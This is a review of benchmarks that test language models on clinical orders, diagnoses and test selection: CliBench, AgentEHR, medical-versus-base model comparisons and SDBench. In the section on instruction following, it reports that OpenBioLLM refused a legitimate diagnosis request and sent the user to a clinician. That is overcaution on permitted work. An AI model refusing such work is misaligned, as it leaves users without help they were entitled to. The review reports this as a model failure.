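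Ma and colleagues' claim about size therefore fairly describes their scores but is not a good guide to models in general. The Qwen3.5 results suggest that a larger model can improve on tasks like these, and that a small model can improve even more by learning what the task requires.

### How small a difference CliBench can detect

CliBench is too imprecise for fine comparisons between models. For example, GPT-4o suggested about 15,400 procedures for the 1,100 admissions, and only about 60 matched any of the roughly 2,600 recorded. With so few matches, chance alone could easily have produced 45 or 75, which would have given an F1 of about 0.5 or 0.84 out of 100. Two models with procedure scores in this range may be equally good.

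A small change to the matching program could affect scores more than the choice of model. Suppose that 110 of the patients had a central line with the code 02HV33Z, and that GPT-4o proposed a central line for all of them but the program picked a neighbouring code each time. Correcting this one match would raise GPT-4o's procedure score from 0.67 to about 1.9 without any change in what the model wrote.

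Luck is less of a problem for lab tests, where GPT-4o had about 6,300 matches across 1,064 admissions. The gap of almost five points between GPT-4o and the 3B model is probably too large to be due to which patients were sampled. But the gap could disappear if Ma and colleagues told the models how many tests to list, or asked for individual measurements rather than panels. A larger sample wouldn't solve this, because the models would get the same instructions for every additional patient.

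Large score differences are more informative than small ones, but only within one task. A model with a prescription score of 47 almost certainly named more of the recorded medicines, or fewer unrecorded ones, than a model with a score of 20. A doctor would still have to judge whether its prescriptions were safer.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of CliBench with models from 2025 or 2026. The newest results on similar tasks come from benchmarks with different inputs and answer keys, so they can't show how much models have improved since GPT-4o scored 17.18 on lab tests in CliBench. On one of these benchmarks, AgentEHR-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 38.8 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 31.6.

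If a newer model scored higher on lab tests with the original prompt and scoring, the gain could come from better judgement or only from naming measurements instead of panels. It would help to run each model twice, once with the original prompt and once with an added sentence explaining that the record lists every measurement separately. If the added sentence raised GPT-4o's score as much as switching to a newer model did, most of the apparent progress would be due to format.

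## Whether medical training helps

CliBench includes four medical-domain models and the general-purpose models they are based on. Comparing each medical model with its base model best isolates the effect of medical training, because the two have the same size and design.

BioMistral is Mistral AI's Mistral Instruct model, trained further on open-access medical articles. Ma and colleagues used a variant that blends BioMistral with the original model. Like Meditron, Asclepius is based on Llama 2, but it was trained on questions and answers generated from published case reports. OpenBioLLM is Llama 3 trained further on medical instructions and rankings of answers.

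### Four medical models and their bases

All four medical models scored below their base models on lab tests at the finest level. On prescriptions, BioMistral scored far below its base model and the other three scored slightly below theirs. The table also gives precision and the average number of items each model listed per patient, which is calculated from precision and recall as for GPT-4o.

| Model | Lab F1 | Lab precision | Lab tests listed | Prescription F1 | Prescription precision | Medicines listed |
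|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 15.97 | 31.71 | 15.9 | 26.27 | 33.64 | 11.8 |
| BioMistral | 11.70 | 35.59 | 9.3 | 19.21 | 38.73 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.15 | 57.56 | 3.1 | 8.86 | 26.21 | 3.7 |
| Meditron | 6.04 | 41.12 | 3.7 | 8.46 | 24.60 | 3.8 |
| Asclepius | 5.52 | 26.12 | 5.6 | 8.57 | 39.60 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.03 | 26.30 | 20.7 | 27.59 | 32.58 | 13.5 |
| OpenBioLLM | 11.71 | 37.97 | 8.6 | 27.00 | 48.18 | 7.2 |

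BioMistral and OpenBioLLM had higher precision than their base models on both tasks, but lower F1 scores because they listed only about half as many items. Their higher precision doesn't show that they chose better, because a model that stops early has usually listed its highest-confidence items, such as a blood count.

The Llama 2 comparisons are less informative. Llama 2 listed about three lab tests per patient, while the record had 47, so it and the two medical models built from it barely did the task. The procedure scores don't help either. Asclepius scored highest of the four at 0.60, against 0.00 for Llama 2, but its score is based on about 12 matches.

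General instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and suitable replies, made a much bigger difference than medical training. Llama 3 Instruct 8B, the instruction-tuned version of OpenBioLLM's base, scored 39.63 on prescriptions and 18.78 on lab tests. The instruction-tuned Llama 2 scored 29.55 on prescriptions, more than three times Meditron's score.

### Did the models forget how to follow instructions?

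Ma and colleagues suggest that medical training weakened the models' general abilities, and call for better instruction tuning in medicine. This is plausible. Journal articles don't contain requests and replies, so a model trained on them for a long time may become worse at doing what a user asks.

Their sample outputs illustrate these failures. All were responses to a request to diagnose one woman with lung cancer that had spread to her hip bone. OpenBioLLM replied that it was "unable to provide diagnoses for this case" and told the user to consult a clinician. BioMistral began with real diagnoses, such as hypertension and a blood clot, but then listed radiation therapy, the cancer drug erlotinib, the painkiller Percocet, a laxative and an antibiotic.

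If OpenBioLLM also refused some of the ordering requests, the average length of its lists may be misleading. An average of seven medicines could mean about seven for every patient, or about fourteen for half of them and none for the rest. The scores would be similar in both cases, but a doctor would notice a refusal at once and might not notice that a list was missing half the medicines.

The explanation fits BioMistral best. It is the only one of the four whose base model had instruction tuning, and it scored 27% lower than that base on both lab tests and prescriptions. The base models of the other three were much less able to follow instructions to begin with. When asked for the same woman's diagnoses, the original Llama 3 summarized her case instead of listing them. For the models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3, it is more accurate to say that medical training was a poor substitute for general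 instruction tuning.

Medical training did help a little with diagnosis. Averaged over all code levels, F1 was 9.17 for Meditron and 7.38 for Asclepius, compared with 4.12 for Llama 2. OpenBioLLM scored 17.78 and Llama 3 scored 15.62.

### Testing each pair with its own best prompt

Ma and colleagues wrote one prompt for each task, and it may have suited some models better than others. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by choosing a prompt for each model separately. It compared seven medical language models with their base models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams.

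For most models, the researchers tried ten randomly chosen prompt layouts and a default one, and kept whichever worked best on separate practice questions. With three worked examples in the prompt, they tried ten sets of examples with each of the 11 layouts, for 110 combinations. To allow for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or loss only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

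With three worked examples, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The zero-shot win rate was 9.4%, but it rose to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and did not account for differences due to chance. A developer who tests a new medical model this way could easily believe that the training had worked.

The best prompts for two models can be very similar. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended study, shows the best layouts for Clinical-Camel and Llama 2 on one set of clinical questions. The instructions were identical, and the layouts differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". With three worked examples, Clinical-Camel won none of its comparisons when each model used its own best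 prompt, but 54.5% when both used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel.

The extended study tests ten medical models and adds questions about real clinical notes, which are closer to what a model reads in CliBench. The table shows how often the medical models won, tied and lost, in percent. In the rows marked "letters only", software let the models write only the letter of an answer option.

| Test | Won | Tied | Lost |
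|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, zero-shot | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, zero-shot, letters only | 16.9 | 68.5 | 14.6 |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot, letters only | 34.7 | 37.3 | 28.0 |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

The "letters only" results are the best evidence that poor instruction-following explains much of the deficit. When the models could answer only with one of a few letters, their losses on medical knowledge fell by more than half. They still won only slightly more often than they lost, so the training seems to have added little usable knowledge. A test like CliBench requires an open list of orders, which can't be restricted to a few letters, so poor instruction-following will have its full effect on a model's score.

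Fine-tuning both models in a pair on the task also removed the medical models' losses on medical knowledge, but their average advantage was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, nearly all comparisons became ties.

BioMistral is an example of how exam results can mislead. It was the only model that won more often than it lost on medical knowledge both with and without worked examples. But on clinical notes without worked examples, it lost half of its comparisons and won only an eighth. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and fragments that rarely appear in journal articles. The questions about notes covered tasks such as interpreting abbreviations and determining whether a patient had diabetes, so even they don't measure how well a model chooses an order.

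### Newer medical models

More recent medical models usually beat their base models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and ranked them by average win rate against one another. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open model Gemma 3, had a win rate of 0.378 at 4 billion parameters, compared with 0.321 for Gemma 3. At 27 billion parameters, the win rates were 0.502 and 0.461.

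Baichuan-M3, a medical model built on Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, scored slightly lower than its base on tasks with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) but higher on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516).

Part of the improvement since 2024 may come from more forgiving marking. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so they wrote a grading program that accepts a correct answer in several forms, whereas Jeong and colleagues marked ambiguous answers as wrong. But marking is unlikely to explain all of MedGemma's advantage. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared the 4-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and Gemma on 1,273 licensing exam questions, using the same prompt and settings. MedGemma answered 53.3% correctly, 6.8 percentage points more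 than Gemma.

MedGemma's advantage may lie mostly in recalling medical knowledge. *MedMeta* (2026) tests models on writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. AI judges preferred MedGemma's conclusions to Gemma's when both wrote from memory. When both had source material, neither the AI judges nor human experts found a significant difference. CliBench provides the patient's record but no guidelines, so a model has to recall which tests to order for, say, suspected sepsis. Better recall could therefore help with orders, but only if the model also writes a full list.

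A hospital can also look beyond a medical model and its base, and a newer general-purpose model may beat both. In the tests in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), MedGemma 4B scored about 17% higher than its base in relative terms, but Qwen3-8B, which had no special medical training, had the highest average score. Even the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking beat several larger medical models.

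There is less evidence on treatment decisions. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) used an AI judge to compare each psychiatric management plan with a reference answer. MedGemma scored 81.7%, while leading general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored roughly 96%. Those models are probably far larger than MedGemma, so the gap doesn't show that medical training did any harm.

*MediRec* (2025) covers a task closer to CliBench's, recommending medicines for patients in China. Without fine-tuning, Baichuan-M1, a medical model with 14 billion parameters, gave steadier results than three general-purpose models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, though its larger size may explain part of this. For every model, fine-tuning on the task made a much bigger difference than the choice of model.

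### Training on a hospital's own records

A model can learn from published articles which antibiotics treat sepsis, but not which blood tests the Boston hospital runs on every new patient. Hospital records do contain that information, so whether training on them helps is a separate question.

CliBench offers only a small test of whether medical training helps. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct 8B on diagnoses from MIMIC-IV. Its average F1 across code levels rose from 28.37 to 29.50, and its F1 on exact codes rose from 8.39 to 9.27. They trained only a small set of added parameters and suggest that training all of the model's parameters might work better.

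CliBench reports no fine-tuned scores for orders, although it includes training data from more than 300,000 admissions each for lab tests and prescriptions. Fine-tuning might well improve scores on orders more than it did on diagnoses, because it would also show the model how the hospital records orders. EHR-R1 was trained on the same database, and its large advantage on its 24 decision tasks also suggests that fine-tuning would help with orders.

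In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Lang1, a family of models from New York University, from scratch on 80 billion tokens from the university hospital's records and 627 billion from the internet. They then fine-tuned the models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, have a long stay or return within 30 days, how serious the patient's other illnesses were, and whether the insurer would refuse to pay.

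These are predictions rather than orders, and Jiang and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Model | Fine-tuned on the five tasks? | Average AUROC |
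|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | Yes | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Yes | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (671B) | No | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | No | 59.5% |

The gap of almost 13 points between Lang1-1B and DeepSeek R1 combines the effects of training on hospital records and training on the tasks. Llama 3.2 1B is a fairer comparison because it is the same size as Lang1-1B and had the same kind of training on the tasks. It also scored almost 13 points lower than Lang1-1B, which suggests that training on the records helped a great deal.

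Published medical text was not a good replacement for them. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 1B that had been trained further on biomedical text, and Lang1-1B beat it no matter how many fine-tuning examples the two models were given. The gap in predicting readmission was widest, at 17.9 points, when each model had only 100 examples.

But before fine-tuning, Lang1 did about as well as guessing or worse on the five tasks, however many records it had been trained on. General instruction tuning did not help, so the problem was not just a failure to follow the prompt. If the same is true of orders, a hospital that trains a model on its notes will also need to fine-tune it on examples of the orders the hospital wants.

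Lang1 learned more than local habits. On readmissions at the Boston hospital, a version fine-tuned on New York patients scored only 1.2 points lower than one fine-tuned on Boston patients. Predictions of orders may transfer less well, since a hospital's routines affect which tests it runs together more than they affect whether a patient gets sick again.

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2026) found much better zero-shot results on Boston records. Without fine-tuning, DeepSeek R1 predicted deaths from notes written in the first 24 hours with an AUROC of 90.75%, compared with 87.97% for GatorTron, an older type of language model trained on clinical text and fine-tuned for the task. Medical versions of newer language models had no clear advantage. *ClinicRealm* excluded several models, including Meditron, from the zero-shot comparison because they did not follow the prompt.

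Models predicted deaths well in both studies, with DeepSeek R1 reaching an AUROC of 94.2% in New York. The results for readmissions differed: OpenAI's o3-mini reached 87.59% in Boston without fine-tuning, while DeepSeek R1 got no more than 71.1% in New York. The models, patients and notes all differed, so a hospital would have to test a model on its own records to know which result to expect.

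## The same decisions when the model must search the record itself

CliBench gives a model a short summary of the patient, but a doctor using a hospital's record system has to find the important facts among thousands of entries. *AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) made this search part of the test. The model starts with only a patient's identifier, a date and time, and a task, such as determining which laboratory tests the patient needs. It then searches the raw tables of MIMIC as an agent and returns a list of items.

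### How the agent searches

The agent takes one action at a time, each a call to a tool, such as a request for all lab results between two dates. The reply is called an observation. The agent adds both to its history of the case and uses that history to choose the next action. It continues until it calls a "finish" tool with its answer or reaches the limit of 100 turns. Researchers call this basic loop ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

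For the woman with septic shock, an agent asked for prescriptions might list the available tables, read her admission entry, fetch her latest lab results and find the high lactate. It might then look up ceftriaxone in the list of permitted answers and finish.

The agent has 19 tools. Seven search the patient's records, three describe how the tables are laid out, and three search the list of permitted answers, including by meaning. Four look up medical literature and reference works, which CliBench's models could not do. The last two let the agent write down its reasoning and finish the task. None can place an order, whereas agents in *PhysicianBench* (2026) can also create entries in the record.

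In an average prescription case, the patient's file has about 1,800 entries in 24 tables and covers more than a year. The agent can hold at most 64,000 tokens in its context, so it usually has to choose what to read.

### The tasks and their answer keys

Three of the six tasks cover lab tests, prescriptions and procedures. The other three cover diagnoses, microbiology tests and transfers between hospital units. Blood cultures, which are probably missing from CliBench's answer key, are part of the microbiology task here.

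To create a case, Liao and colleagues pick an event from a patient's record, set the time to one minute before it and hide everything recorded later. The event can come at any point in a hospital stay, while CliBench uses only the first batch of decisions. The answer key appears to contain only the items recorded at the time of the event. The table describes the ordering tasks in the main set of cases.

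| Task | Cases | Permitted answers | Recorded items, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 589 | 1,170 | 30.26 |
| Prescriptions | 515 | 1,813 | 7.65 |
| Procedures | 529 | 231 | 2.46 |

The permitted lab tests are single measurements from the hospital's own list. For procedures, Liao and colleagues merged 85,257 codes into the 231 clinically meaningful categories of the Clinical Classifications Software, a US scheme. The woman's central line would normally count as a vascular catheterization, so the agent wouldn't need to specify the exact position of its tip.

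Prescriptions are coded in ATC. Liao and colleagues call the 1,813 permitted answers pharmacological groups, but ATC has only about 900 groups at its fourth level, so many of the answers must be individual drugs. If so, cefotaxime would not count as a match for ceftriaxone, although it does in CliBench.

The benchmark has three sets of cases. Liao and colleagues gave each MIMIC-IV case a rarity score, which is higher when the items recorded for that case are uncommon in the database. They drew the Common set from cases at or below the average score and the Rare set from those above it. The third set comes from MIMIC-III, an older database with a different table layout but from the same Boston hospital, so it doesn't test whether an agent can handle another hospital's practices.

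### Scores with the basic loop

The table shows zero-shot F1 scores out of 100 on the Common set for five models using ReAct.

| Model | Lab tests | Prescriptions | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.5 | 7.6 | 26.9 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 18.6 | 16.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 13.0 | 7.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.9 | 10.8 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.7 | 6.7 | 27.4 |

Neither GPT-5-mini nor Grok-4.1-fast was the strongest model of its time. OpenAI's full GPT-5 was already available, and Grok-4.1-fast is a version of xAI's model built for speed. Across all six tasks, GPT-5-mini averaged 23.0 and Grok-4.1-fast 25.0. GPT-5.6 Sol later averaged much higher on AgentEHR-Bench, but the set-up may have differed, and an average doesn't show whether the gain extends to prescriptions.

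The low lab scores are surprising, because the panel problem should be smaller here than in CliBench. The record the agent searches lists hemoglobin and platelets separately, and the agent is instructed to provide as many tests as possible. Hospital patients often have the same blood tests every morning, so a program that repeated the patient's latest batch, which one of the tools returns, might score higher than all five models. Liao and colleagues do not report such a baseline, so it is unclear how much clinical judgement the task requires.

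### Summaries and lessons from past cases

During a long search, an agent can easily overlook an early finding. A slightly low platelet count may seem unimportant on turn 5, until the agent finds on turn 40 that the patient is receiving heparin, which can cause a dangerous fall in platelets. An earlier method, ReSum, periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary, so the agent loses any detail the summary omits.

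Liao and colleagues' method, RetroSum, keeps the history. Every ten turns, the model reviews the whole search and writes a new summary, which it adds to the history as a guide. This version, which is still zero-shot, raised GPT-5-mini's score from 21.5 to 25.7 on lab tests and from 7.6 to 11.3 on prescriptions, but lowered its procedure score slightly. Grok-4.1-fast gained almost two points on prescriptions, stayed level on lab tests and lost almost three points on procedures.

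A second version, which Liao and colleagues call "evolved", learns from past cases. The model first attempts 100 training cases for each task, compares its answers with the correct ones and writes down lessons about searching and summarizing. For each new patient, a program finds the most similar past case and adds its lessons to the prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so this isn't fine-tuning, but it's no longer zero-shot. GPT-5-mini's scores rose further, to 29.9 on lab tests and 15.4 on prescriptions.

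The paper's headline gain of "up to 29.16%" matches the evolved version of RetroSum's lead over ReSum with Qwen3-30B. The zero-shot version led ReSum by about 19% with the same model. Compared with the basic loop, zero-shot RetroSum raised the six-task average by only about 5% for GPT-5-mini and 4% for Grok-4.1-fast. Stronger models may keep track of a long search more easily, so summaries may help them less.

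### How agents get stuck

Liao and colleagues also counted six kinds of interaction error, but only on the diagnosis task. An agent may:

- finish without a usable answer, for example because it wrote a tool call incorrectly;
- make exactly the same call five times in a row;
- use one tool ten times in a row with almost the same input;
- make similar calls more than 15 times over the whole search;
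- call a tool that doesn't exist or give it invalid input;
- never consult the list of permitted answers.

In unsuccessful cases, the agents' main errors were repeating searches and not checking the list of permitted names. In one case, an agent searched a patient's admission entries for "vomiting" ten times in a row, although every search found nothing. Another spent 100 turns reading records and then answered with "Lung cancer", "Pneumothorax" and three other diagnoses in its own words. The answer was invalid because the agent had never checked the list.

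These errors differ from omissions and commissions in a patient's care. The agent that named lung cancer may have understood the patient well, and CliBench would have converted its answer to codes. A low score in AgentEHR can therefore reflect poor use of the tools as well as poor medical judgement.

Evolved RetroSum made 92.3% fewer errors than ReasoningBank, another method that learns from past cases. ReasoningBank was a weak baseline, at least with Qwen3-30B, where it scored only 3.9 on diagnosis, compared with 9.6 for the basic loop. These error counts may also be a poor guide to the ordering tasks, because an average lab answer has 30 items to look up, which gives an agent many more chances to get stuck.

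### Why procedures and prescriptions change places

At CliBench's finest level, GPT-4o did best on prescriptions and worst on procedures. Of the three ordering tasks in AgentEHR, all five models scored highest on procedures, and four scored lowest on prescriptions. The number of permitted answers changed in the same direction. The table compares how often a random pick would be right in each test.

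| Task | CliBench, finest level | AgentEHR, Common set |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Prescriptions | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| Procedures | 0.003% | 1.1% |

A random pick is about 380 times as likely to be right for procedures in AgentEHR as in CliBench, but about one twenty-fourth as likely for prescriptions. In Ma and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's procedure score rose from 0.67 on exact codes to 6.94 with 881 broader groups and 15.19 with 113. AgentEHR uses 231 groups, which is between those two levels, so the broader groups probably account for much, but not all, of the rise in procedure scores from CliBench to AgentEHR.

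Hindsight may account for some of the rest. MIMIC gives only the date of a billed procedure, so Liao and colleagues set the time of each one to a second before midnight, which lets the agent read almost everything from that day. If the woman's doctor placed a central line at nine in the morning, an X-ray report from that afternoon might describe the position of its tip. The agent would only have to recognize that the procedure had happened, whereas CliBench's models saw only the admission record.

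Prescriptions became harder in another way. CliBench's first batch includes home medicines that a model can copy, but a batch from the third day might contain only potassium and a laxative. AgentEHR prompts the agent for "all necessary" categories of medicine, so the agent might reasonably include the antibiotic the woman is already receiving. If the answer key has only the new orders, the antibiotic would count as an error.

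The two studies also combine results across patients differently. Ma and colleagues add up the counts across patients before calculating F1, while Liao and colleagues define F1 for each case and appear to average the results. Suppose a model names one correct procedure for each of two patients, one with a single recorded procedure and one with nine. Averaging its F1 scores of 100 and 20 gives 60, while adding up the counts first gives 33.

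AgentEHR's own results show that the ranking of tasks can easily change. Qwen3-30B scored 24.7 on procedures in the Common set but only 1.2 in MIMIC-III, where procedures were again the worst of the three ordering tasks. Liao and colleagues say MIMIC-III is harder because its records are denser and noisier. But only the scores for diagnoses and procedures fell, while those for the other four tasks rose, some only slightly. Diagnoses and procedures are also the only two tasks whose answer keys depend on converting billing codes into broader groups, so a problem with the dates or the conversion seems at least as likely as noise.

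The scores from CliBench and AgentEHR can't be read as a trend, because the models, patients, answer keys and scoring all changed together. The rise on procedures, from GPT-4o's 0.67 to GPT-5-mini's 26.9, and the fall on prescriptions therefore don't show whether models got better or worse at these decisions, or whether searching hurt their results. Measuring the effect of searching would require testing one model on the same patients with and without it. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) made this comparison with fictional patients. Diagnosis was the only task on which all three models did better by searching than by reading the full chart, while the full chart was better for summarizing and finding evidence. The tasks did not include orders.

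### Later tests

Newer models have also scored poorly on prescriptions. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turned hospital stays from MIMIC-IV into a series of decisions and had models question simulated patients, nurses and laboratories before each one. GPT-5.4 scored 37.9 on procedures and 9.7 on medicines, and the other six models also did worst on medicines. The benchmark told the models how many items to submit, so list length can't explain the gap. It also left out decisions to continue a medicine the patient was already receiving, which removed the easy matches.

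They conclude that models usually suggest a plausible class of medicine but rarely the specific drug, which doesn't fit their scores well. GPT-5.4 chose the right type of action, such as starting or stopping a medicine, 56% of the time. If all of those answers had been in the right therapeutic group, partial credit alone would have brought its score to about 17. Its score was lower, so many of the answers must have been outside that group, unless the program often failed to recognize drug names.

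An answer can differ from the record and still be reasonable. For a patient with a painful pancreatic cyst who could not eat, one model started the painkiller hydromorphone. The recorded decision was to start intravenous fluids, so the model scored zero, although a doctor might well order both.

Later decisions were also harder. GPT-5.4's F1 on procedures and medicines fell from 21 at the first such decision point to below 3 by the fourth. This supports the idea that AgentEHR's prescriptions are harder partly because they can come from any point in a stay. Collecting more of the available information had almost no correlation with decision quality (r = 0.08).

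In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when models did not have to search. They gave models a real hospital patient's record up to a decision point and compared the answers with a key reviewed by physicians. Across 12 models, the median F1 was 48.4 for identifying the relevant evidence but only 11.8 for choosing the next actions. The best score for actions was 25.0, from GPT-5.6 Terra. On 50 of the same decision points, three physicians scored an average of 19.2 points higher than the models for actions.

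## Choosing tests one at a time

An agent in AgentEHR searches for results that already exist, but a doctor with a new patient has to choose which tests to order, and each result affects the next choice. If the urine of the woman with septic shock showed no sign of infection, her doctor would look for the infection elsewhere, perhaps with a chest X-ray or a CT scan.

Two research groups have tested models on choosing tests one at a time. The model starts with a short description of the patient, requests a test, sees the result and then chooses the next step. One group compares the model's orders with guidelines, and the other checks whether the orders led to the right diagnosis and how much they cost. CliBench instead marks orders against the list in the patient's record.

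### Abdominal pain in 2,400 real patients

The earlier experiment, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2024), uses MIMIC-IV records of 2,400 people who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 had pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) and 257 had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon).

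The model first reads only the history of the present illness. It can then request a physical examination, laboratory results or imaging, but it must name each test or scan. Software returns the results from the patient's record. The model continues requesting information until it is confident enough to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

In the paper's example, a patient has had pain in the upper abdomen for four days, starting after a heavy dinner. The model first requests a physical examination, which finds tenderness. It then requests a complete blood count and a test for amylase, an enzyme from the pancreas. The amylase is 157 units per liter, and the model diagnoses pancreatitis.

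Even in this example, the diagnosis looks hasty. For a patient with typical pain, the usual criteria also require an enzyme level at least three times the upper limit of normal, or a scan that shows the disease. The upper limit for amylase is typically about 100, so a careful doctor would have wanted another enzyme test or a scan.

Hager and colleagues tested five 70-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2, three of them general-purpose (Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM) and two medical (Clinical Camel and Meditron). They could not test GPT-4 because MIMIC's terms of use at the time prohibited sending records to outside services such as OpenAI's. The five models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Researchers with credentials can run newer models on the same cases, which are available through Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert's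 *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* (2024).

The two medical models could not follow the step-by-step instructions, so they were tested only on a simpler version that provided all the information at once. Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients in this version. The models were 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than the doctors, and neither medical model was significantly better overall than the general-purpose ones.

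The table shows how the three general-purpose models did, in percent.

| | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested a physical examination | 98.1 | 87.7 | 63.9 |
| Recognized a low lab result as low | 26.5 | 70.2 | 45.8 |
| Recognized a high lab result as high | 50.1 | 77.2 | 24.1 |
| Correct diagnosis, all information provided | 58.8 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| Correct diagnosis, model requests information | 45.5 | 54.9 | 53.9 |

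Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points when the models had to request the information themselves. Tests they didn't request may not explain the whole drop, because the full record also contains hints about what the doctors suspected. For example, if a patient's file includes a scan of the bile ducts, a doctor probably suspected a problem there.

### Missing tests and misread results

Hager and colleagues marked the lab orders by category. They used the guidelines for each disease to define categories of necessary tests, such as tests for inflammation or pancreatic enzymes, and a model had to order only one test from each. This is much more lenient than requiring a model to match a list of 47 recorded items, and a missing category is much better evidence of an omission than low recall in CliBench.

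No model consistently ordered a test from every necessary category, although the patients' doctors had done so. OASST, the best of the three, requested a test for inflammation for 93.3% of the patients with appendicitis. But among those with pancreatitis, it requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% and correctly diagnosed only 44.1%. The models also often diagnosed patients without requesting an abdominal scan, even though scans were the most useful information for them in every disease except pancreatitis.

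Getting a lab result didn't always help, because the models could misread it. In a separate test, the models were given each result with its normal range and had to classify it as low, normal or high. For instance, a hemoglobin of 9 is low if the normal range is 12 to 16. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but Llama 2 Chat did worse than that on low results, and WizardLM did worse on high ones. Current models are almost certainly far better at this.

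The models' diagnoses also depended on the amount and order of the information they received, although the order doesn't change which disease a patient has. Showing the models only the abnormal lab results addressed part of the problem. This makes sense because the software then compared the results with their normal ranges, which the models did badly.

The treatment plans had similar omissions. Hager and colleagues found that the models reliably recommended removing an inflamed appendix and giving antibiotics for diverticulitis. But among patients whose appendicitis a model had correctly diagnosed, OASST recommended antibiotics for only 26%, and the other two models for less than 10%. Some of these plans may have left antibiotics unstated because surgeons routinely give them with this operation.

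Shorthand can't explain the errors with the sickest patients. The models rarely recommended removing part of the colon when it had perforated and never recommended draining infected dead tissue around the pancreas. Some of these errors may have started with the choice of tests, since a model that never requests a scan is unlikely to find a perforation.

### Cases with a gatekeeper and a price list

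A hospital record contains results only for the tests that doctors ordered. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gets around this limit with SDBench, which Microsoft researchers built from 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025. The person or model being tested starts with a two- or three-sentence summary and can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

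Another language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case report and responds to each request. It provides only what a doctor could learn from that question or test, and turns down vague requests such as "blood work". If the report doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result that fits the rest of the case. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, but that reply showed which tests weren't part of the original doctors' workup and discouraged other sensible approaches. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as potential problems, but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

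A program prices each test by converting the request into US billing codes and looking up the prices that a large US health system published in 2023. It found codes for more than 98% of the requests, and a language model estimated prices for the rest. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the next test order.

Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. SDBench doesn't test the choice of treatment, so it covers only lab test orders among the three decisions that CliBench tests. It also covers scans and some procedures, such as biopsies.

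### Who spent what

Nori and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the tests. In the first, 21 physicians from the US and UK worked through cases in a chat window. In the second, 15 off-the-shelf models received a short prompt with no advice on strategy. The third used the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has one model play a panel of five doctors.

One of the panel's five members ranks the possible diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks for mistakes. The panel then agrees on the next step. No model received extra training, but the researchers and physicians designed the panel for this task, so only the off-the-shelf runs show what a plain model would order.

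| Who chose the tests | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, off the shelf | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, off the shelf | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

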